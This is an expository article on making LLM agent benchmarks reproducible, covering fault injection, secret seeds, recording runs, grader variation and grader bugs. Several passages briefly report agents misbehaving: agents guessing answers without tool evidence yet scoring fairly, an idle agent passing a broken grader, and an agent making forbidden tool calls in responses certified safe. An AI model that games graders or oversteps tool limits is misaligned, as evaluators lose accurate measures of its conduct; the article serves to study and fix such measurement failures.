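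Designers also have to decide which faults to include and how often they occur. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) gives each fault a probability, an effect on the tool's response and a rule for whether a retry can succeed. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) bases its mix of faults on problem reports from 1,774 public repositories of MCP tools. Its program sits between the agent and its tools and can delay, alter or withhold a response, or replace it with an error.

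The study ran two open-weight models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, in three agent harnesses on 25 tasks. Faults reduced the average score by 60%, from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger model kept no greater share of its fault-free score than the smaller one. Under faults, it finished 91.1% of its runs and the smaller model finished 95.6%, but this difference could be due to chance. A test without faults would not have shown that the larger model was no better at coping with them.

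The 60% figure doesn't estimate how badly agents perform in everyday use. The mix of faults reflects how common each kind is among reported failures, not how often tools fail. In 91% of the reports behind the mix, the fault was permanent, meaning that the tool kept failing until someone repaired it. Developers are more likely to report such faults than brief ones, so Iannillo and colleagues describe their mix as a stress test. Some tasks may also have become impossible, in which case even an ideal agent would have lost points.

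Their grading method can also make an agent appear robust when it is guessing. Out of 450 runs with faults, 27 received a fair score for an answer without proper evidence from the tools, and in 17 of these the agent never called a tool. To detect guessing, the grader has to check whether the agent got its answer from the tools or reported that they had failed.

*EvoArena* (2026) tests agents in environments that keep changing. The agents completed only 10.6% to 39.1% of chains of related steps, depending on the test set, and did much better on single steps. The changes probably account for only part of this gap, because completing a chain is harder than completing one step even if nothing changes.

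### Many seeds, some of them secret

A benchmark can include varied conditions and failures and still be repeatable if it uses many seeds and each run is deterministic given its seed. PEGASUS scenarios work this way. A single published seed isn't enough, even with sticky actions. If that seed also determines which actions repeat, the game is deterministic again and the Brute can memorise it.

Designers can therefore publish some seeds for development and keep others secret for evaluation. One secret seed would usually be enough to expose agent E, because its expected score drops by 17 points and the standard deviation is only about 4. This comparison is fair only if the published and secret seeds produce equally difficult tasks. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 are deliberately harder than the public ones, so a lower score on them isn't by itself a sign of memorisation.

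*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) applies part of this approach to tool failures. Each possible fault has its own seed, which depends on the task, trial, step and attempt, among other things. The study describes this as a comparison under matched faults. But the seed also depends on the name of the method under test, so two methods can face different faults in the same trial. Their average fault rates match, but the comparison doesn't gain the precision that common random numbers would add.

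Random conditions also help researchers find out why an agent fails. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) tests agents in a grid world on 50 randomly generated episodes per grid size, with noisy observations, a partly hidden grid and changing conditions. It then switches on one difficulty at a time to measure the effect of each.

Secret seeds protect only against memorising what the seeds control. If the seeds determine only when a refund call fails, and the customer's request and the correct order stay the same, an agent can still memorise which order to refund. *Continual-ARC* (2026), a benchmark of grid puzzles, therefore keeps the rules of its private puzzles secret and generates fresh examples from them. Its developers also tested the new rules on 1,920 public puzzles and dropped six rules that solved at least one. Entrants submit their code, and the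 private puzzles never leave the evaluator's machines.

Even new tasks may not require new skills. If the task generator is public, a developer can train a model on millions of similar tasks, and the model's score on the private tasks may be weak evidence of how it handles unfamiliar problems. For this reason, *ARC-AGI-3* recommends that private tasks differ substantially from public ones.

A benchmark can use many seeds and still be unrealistic. If the simulated payment service fails in 20% of calls and the real one in 2%, a thousand seeds give a precise estimate of how the agent performs with a service that fails ten times too often. Evaluators need data from real services to set the failure rates, and those rates change over time. An agent's average score can also hide rare but serious failures, so a bank might care more about the agent's worst results across seeds.

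Keeping seeds secret makes results harder to check, because outsiders can't replay a run without its seed. The evaluator can retire a test set, publish its seeds and recordings, and then start a new set. Scores on the old and new sets are comparable only if the two are equally difficult, which the evaluator can check by running some of the same agents on both.

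## What a benchmark must fix, record and report

Another laboratory can check a retired test set only if the recordings are complete and the environment can still be rebuilt. Many published scores don't meet these conditions. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) described a "pervasive lack of reproducibility" in agent evaluation and found errors that had inflated scores on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

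They also reran three elaborate agents on HumanEval. A simple method, which called a model again at a higher temperature each time its program failed the example tests, was about as accurate as the best of these agents. One of the three cost over 50 times as much. Readers who saw only the accuracy could easily have attributed it to the agents' elaborate designs.

The same researchers and many others then built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs agents on nine benchmarks through one shared harness and logs every model call. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs with nine models, at a total cost of about $40,000. Before HAL, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of these models using the same agent harness.

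A shared harness removes many accidental differences between evaluations, but it can't control which model is served under a given name. Some providers changed the model behind a name without notice, and resellers could offer versions of a model with different numerical precision under one name.

### What each kind of environment allows

A benchmark designer can guarantee more about the environment than about the agent. *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) evaluates agents on tasks in simulated power grids. In one task, the agent adjusts four controller settings until a model of a solar plant passes eight tests. The published cases and simulator settings make the evaluator deterministic, while repeated runs measure how much the agent varies. Zhang and colleagues call the benchmark reproducible "in a metric-based sense".

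Each model ran ten times on the solar task. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 succeeded every time, and Haiku 4.5 succeeded nine times. But an agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 35% chance of succeeding ten times in a row, so these counts don't show that Haiku is less reliable. To reproduce the results, another laboratory would need the commercial simulation software, preferably the same version.

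The table shows the strongest kind of reproducibility a benchmark can offer in each setting.

| Setting | Repeating the recorded actions | Running the agent again |
|---|---|---|
| Closed simulator, model on the laboratory's own machines | Outcome | Trajectory, with seeded sampling, deterministic kernels and the same hardware |
| Closed simulator or website replica, hosted model | Outcome | Statistical |
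| Live tools | No guarantee | Statistical, for a stated period |
| Several agents, all scripted or run locally as in the first row | Outcome, if the record includes the order of actions | Trajectory, with a seeded scheduler |
| Several agents or a simulated user, at least one on a hosted model | Outcome, if the record includes everyone's actions and their order | Statistical, for the named partners |

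Replacing live tools with a frozen copy moves a benchmark from the third row to the second, but it may change what the benchmark measures.

### What to fix

To make outcomes reproducible, a benchmark has to fix everything that affects the result of an action.

| What to fix | How | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Environment image | Identify the container by its digest, a hash of its contents | The same name can later refer to a different image |
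| Starting data | Publish a full snapshot, or the generator with its version and inputs | A restored run lacks a login session or a running program |
| Clock | Have the harness supply the date and time to every tool | A shop refuses a return that it accepted yesterday |
| Random numbers | Publish a list of seeds and tie each number to an event | One harmless extra call changes all the later events |
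| Tools and documents | Fix the program versions and store the content they return | Two laboratories search different pages |
| Other parties | Fix the simulated user's model, prompt and settings, and the scheduling rule | A different partner reverses a ranking |
| Resources | Set the reserved memory, the kill limit and the time limit | An agent fails because its container was too small |
| Tasks and grader | Give the version of the task list, the grading code and any judge model | Scores in the same column follow different rules |

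A benchmark's name often doesn't identify its tasks. According to the page *τ-bench (airline, original)* on Princeton University's HAL site, 24 of the 50 airline tasks in TAU-bench have known problems, such as wrong answer keys. The site also has a version with only the other 26 tasks, so a score on "TAU-bench airline" could be for either set.

Designers can also freeze an environment too narrowly. Some coding benchmarks run their tests without network access and store the necessary software packages in advance. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) built such a store from the packages that the reference solutions needed. On tasks chosen because the reference solution changed its packages, 6 of 15 agent-written solutions that had passed the official tests failed with this store. All six passed again once their own packages were available.

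Checking that the reference solution still passes would have missed this fault, though the fault may be rare. In the main sample, simply switching off the network affected the setup of 59 accepted solutions, and none of them was rejected as a result. If those solutions are independent, the true rejection rate could still be as high as about 5%.

### What to record

Some things can't be fixed in advance, so the harness has to save them during the run:

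- Every input that the harness can't recompute, including model outputs, responses from outside services, people's messages, and the time and order of events. An auditor needs these to repeat the run.
- The position of each random number stream whenever the harness saves a state. A stream that restarts from its seed gives the restored run different random numbers.
- The full trajectory, with a label on every action that identifies who took it. Without labels, readers may mistake the grader's actions for the agent's.
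- Every crash, timeout and run that never reached the grader. Otherwise these look like ordinary failures of the agent.

Records need labels that separate the agent's actions from the grader's. TAU-bench's grader carries out the reference solution in the agent's environment, which adds the solution to the list of actions taken. HAL saved this list as the agent's own record. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* found the grader's actions in 68% of HAL's 2,334 airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had called no tools, but the record contained the complete solution. A model trained on these records would have been trained partly on the reference solutions.

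Incomplete records can also leave conflicting results unexplained. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak, 2026) compared two agent systems on 100 prompts, with more detailed measurements for 23 of them. The two sets of records sometimes differ on whether a system completed a prompt. The main records lack complete software versions, model settings and details of individual attempts, so readers can't use them to find out why.

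Full trajectories also let later researchers ask questions that the original study didn't cover. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) reanalysed the published records of a tool-safety study and found that the agent had made a forbidden tool call in 20.6% of the responses that the study had certified as safe.

### What to report

Readers need the following information with every score:

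- The number of runs per task, the spread between them, and what varied (only the agent, or also the seeds, simulated users and grader).
- The dates of the runs, the exact model version and its settings. A model's name may refer to something else six months later.
- The share of runs that finished and the share that the grader scored, with the rule for counting the rest.
- The rule that turns verdicts into a score.
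- The cost in tokens as well as dollars, because prices change. The price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release.
- Replay fidelity, together with what the researchers compared, as in "68 of 71 runs repeated their output, database changes and verdict".

Completion rates matter because the same agent may finish a task in one run and not in the next. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), this happened for 42% of the combinations of agent configuration and task. Averaging only the finished runs would make such an agent look more dependable than it is.

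Masters and colleagues examined 50 popular repositories for training and evaluating agents. None reported the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs next to the main score, and most dropped some failures without showing how many.

Applying different scoring rules to the same saved outputs changed scores by up to 20.9 percentage points. On MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, the pass rate was 34.2% or 13.3%, depending on the definition of a pass. Both figures are correct under their own definitions, but a reader who doesn't know which definition was used can't compare the pass rate with another laboratory's.

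Even a standard cost column can be wrong. HAL listed one run at $149.98, although the model calls had cost $74.99. Its logging software had recorded each response at two levels, and the harness counted both. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* found the error in 44 of the 94 leaderboard rows it could check, so the error also distorted comparisons between agents. HAL's maintainers confirmed the problem within five weeks and added a warning to the site, but as of early November 2026 they had not recalculated the costs.

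### Variation from the grader

Graders that run fixed tests can be very stable. *GameEngineBench* (2026), in which agents write code for a networked game engine, regraded all 1,210 submissions and got the same verdict every time. Ding and colleagues reran the tests for 1,929 saved results from a self-improving coding agent. Rebuilding the containers changed the majority verdict from three runs for 16 of these results (0.83%).

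The same version of the agent still came first after these changes. But it had originally solved 100 of 200 tasks and the runner-up only 87, so a few changed verdicts were unlikely to reverse their order. They could much more easily have reversed a lead of one task.

Verdicts from language models vary more. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), up to one verdict in six changed when GPT-5.5 graded the same work again. Most of these changes cancelled out in the average scores. Replacing GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge raised scores by about 11.5 points but left the ranking unchanged. A company that deploys any agent scoring above 80% could therefore reach a different decision by changing the judge.

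Narrow questions make a judge more consistent. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) had GPT-5 check code against one criterion at a time, repeating each check five times. The verdict varied on 2 of 100 criteria written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and on 9 of 100 written by a smaller Qwen model.

But consistent verdicts can still be wrong. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined failures from five benchmarks and concluded that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%), because either the grader had rejected a valid result or the task was broken.

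#### New versions of a grader

Correcting a grader creates another problem, because old and new scores are then produced under different rules. When τ²-bench's developers corrected the grading of its banking tasks and regraded the saved runs, Gemini 3 Flash moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth. They announced the change and published both sets of scores, so readers could see its effect.

A regrading program can also produce wrong scores without stopping. τ²-bench's program identified one type of telecom run by the agent's name. Four saved files came from a similar agent with a different name, so the program rebuilt their environments without the customer's phone tools, and their scores fell by 59 to 82 percentage points. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* therefore recommends that a regrading program list every changed verdict and stop if too many tool responses differ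 from the record.

#### A grader that replaced the agent's work

A grader can also change the data it is grading. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) studied this problem in TAU-bench, where the grader resets the database before running the reference solution and doesn't restore the agent's data afterwards. The first verdict is unaffected because the grader reads the agent's database before the reset.

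Chen's harness graded each run again after the session ended. By then the database contained the reference solution, so the grader compared the solution with itself, and an agent that did nothing except say goodbye passed the database check.

Chen corrected the results of 4,320 runs on 30 retail tasks by rerunning the recorded tool calls in a clean database. All 33,402 tool responses matched the originals character for character. The overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%.

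| Agent | Original success rate | Corrected success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% |

DeepSeek's original lead was too small to be meaningful. After the correction, DeepSeek trailed Qwen3.7-Plus by 8.8 points (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 15.6), so the fault had hidden a real difference on these tasks. The top two Qwen agents' scores were still too close to rank one above the other.

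Chen also developed eight checks for graders. For example, grading must leave the environment unchanged, and the order in which the grader scores runs must not affect the results. An agent that does nothing must fail, and the reference solution must pass. If the grader crashes, it must restore the data and report the error.

Chen tested these checks by adding faults to graders. The checks caught 54 of the 57 faults that had a detectable effect, and the three they missed were all in graders that hid their own errors. Grading each run twice and comparing only the verdicts caught none of the faults, because a broken grader can repeat the same wrong verdict. The checks can't detect a grader that is too lenient about numbers, such as one that accepts 1000 when the answer is 100.

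### What benchmark papers disclose

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) examines eight well-known agent benchmarks and four older static ones, such as HumanEval. It scores the information in each paper and its code repository as absent (0), partial (0.5) or disclosed (1).

| Information | Agent benchmarks | Static benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
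| Benchmark version, tasks and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Agent harness, tools and environment image | 0.44 | not applicable |
| Model and sampling settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Number of failures of each kind | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Mean | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent benchmarks identified its environment image by a digest, and several gave only a name and tag. AgentBench had the highest score, 0.70, partly because it counted each kind of failure.

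The harness category, which applies only to agents, does not explain any of the gap between the two groups, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi attribute part of the gap to it. Leaving the category out lowers the agent benchmarks' mean to 0.36. The cost scores are inconsistent, because one static benchmark received full marks for reporting its training costs while SWE-bench received zero for doing the same. Without the cost category, the means are 0.47 for agent benchmarks and 0.71 for static ones, so most of the gap remains.

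The audit is a small pilot, and a single auditor scored each paper once. It covers the papers that introduced these benchmarks, some of them years old, so it doesn't show how well laboratories document their results today. A low score doesn't mean the experiments were done carelessly.

Every zero in the audit came from missing information, not from a false statement. Moghadasi and Ghaderi therefore recommend that the harness end every run by writing a manifest, a file that lists the versions, settings, dates and costs. Leaderboards could then require this file with each submission.

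### What to drop first when money is short

Exact repetition of the agent's trajectory is the first requirement to drop, because it depends on deterministic kernels, which slow the model down. Auditing old verdicts and comparing average scores don't require these kernels. A developer who has to reproduce a rare error can turn them on for that investigation.

The next way to save money is to test fewer agents. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) examined 29,923 HAL runs and found that many combinations of model, agent harness and benchmark were missing because evaluations are expensive. Such gaps make it harder to tell whether a score comes from the model or the harness. Dropping a whole model or harness and testing every combination of the rest is better than leaving these gaps.

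The cost also depends on the benchmark. In HAL, one evaluation cost an average of $13 on ScienceAgentBench and over $450 on Online Mind2Web, so ten runs of an average agent would cost about $130 and more than $4,500, respectively. If that many runs are still too expensive, an evaluator can do two or three and draw conclusions only from large differences in score. An evaluator who can afford only one run should report that the score comes from a single run.

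Records should be the last thing to cut, because replacing them means paying for the runs again. Once a harness can write a manifest, each additional manifest costs almost nothing. HAL's logs contain 2.5 billion tokens, roughly 10 gigabytes of plain text, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

Testing the grader also takes little time or compute. Chen's checks took about 11 minutes for the retail tasks and 25 minutes for the airline tasks, without calling a language model. Laboratories should run them before the main evaluation, when faults are easier to fix.
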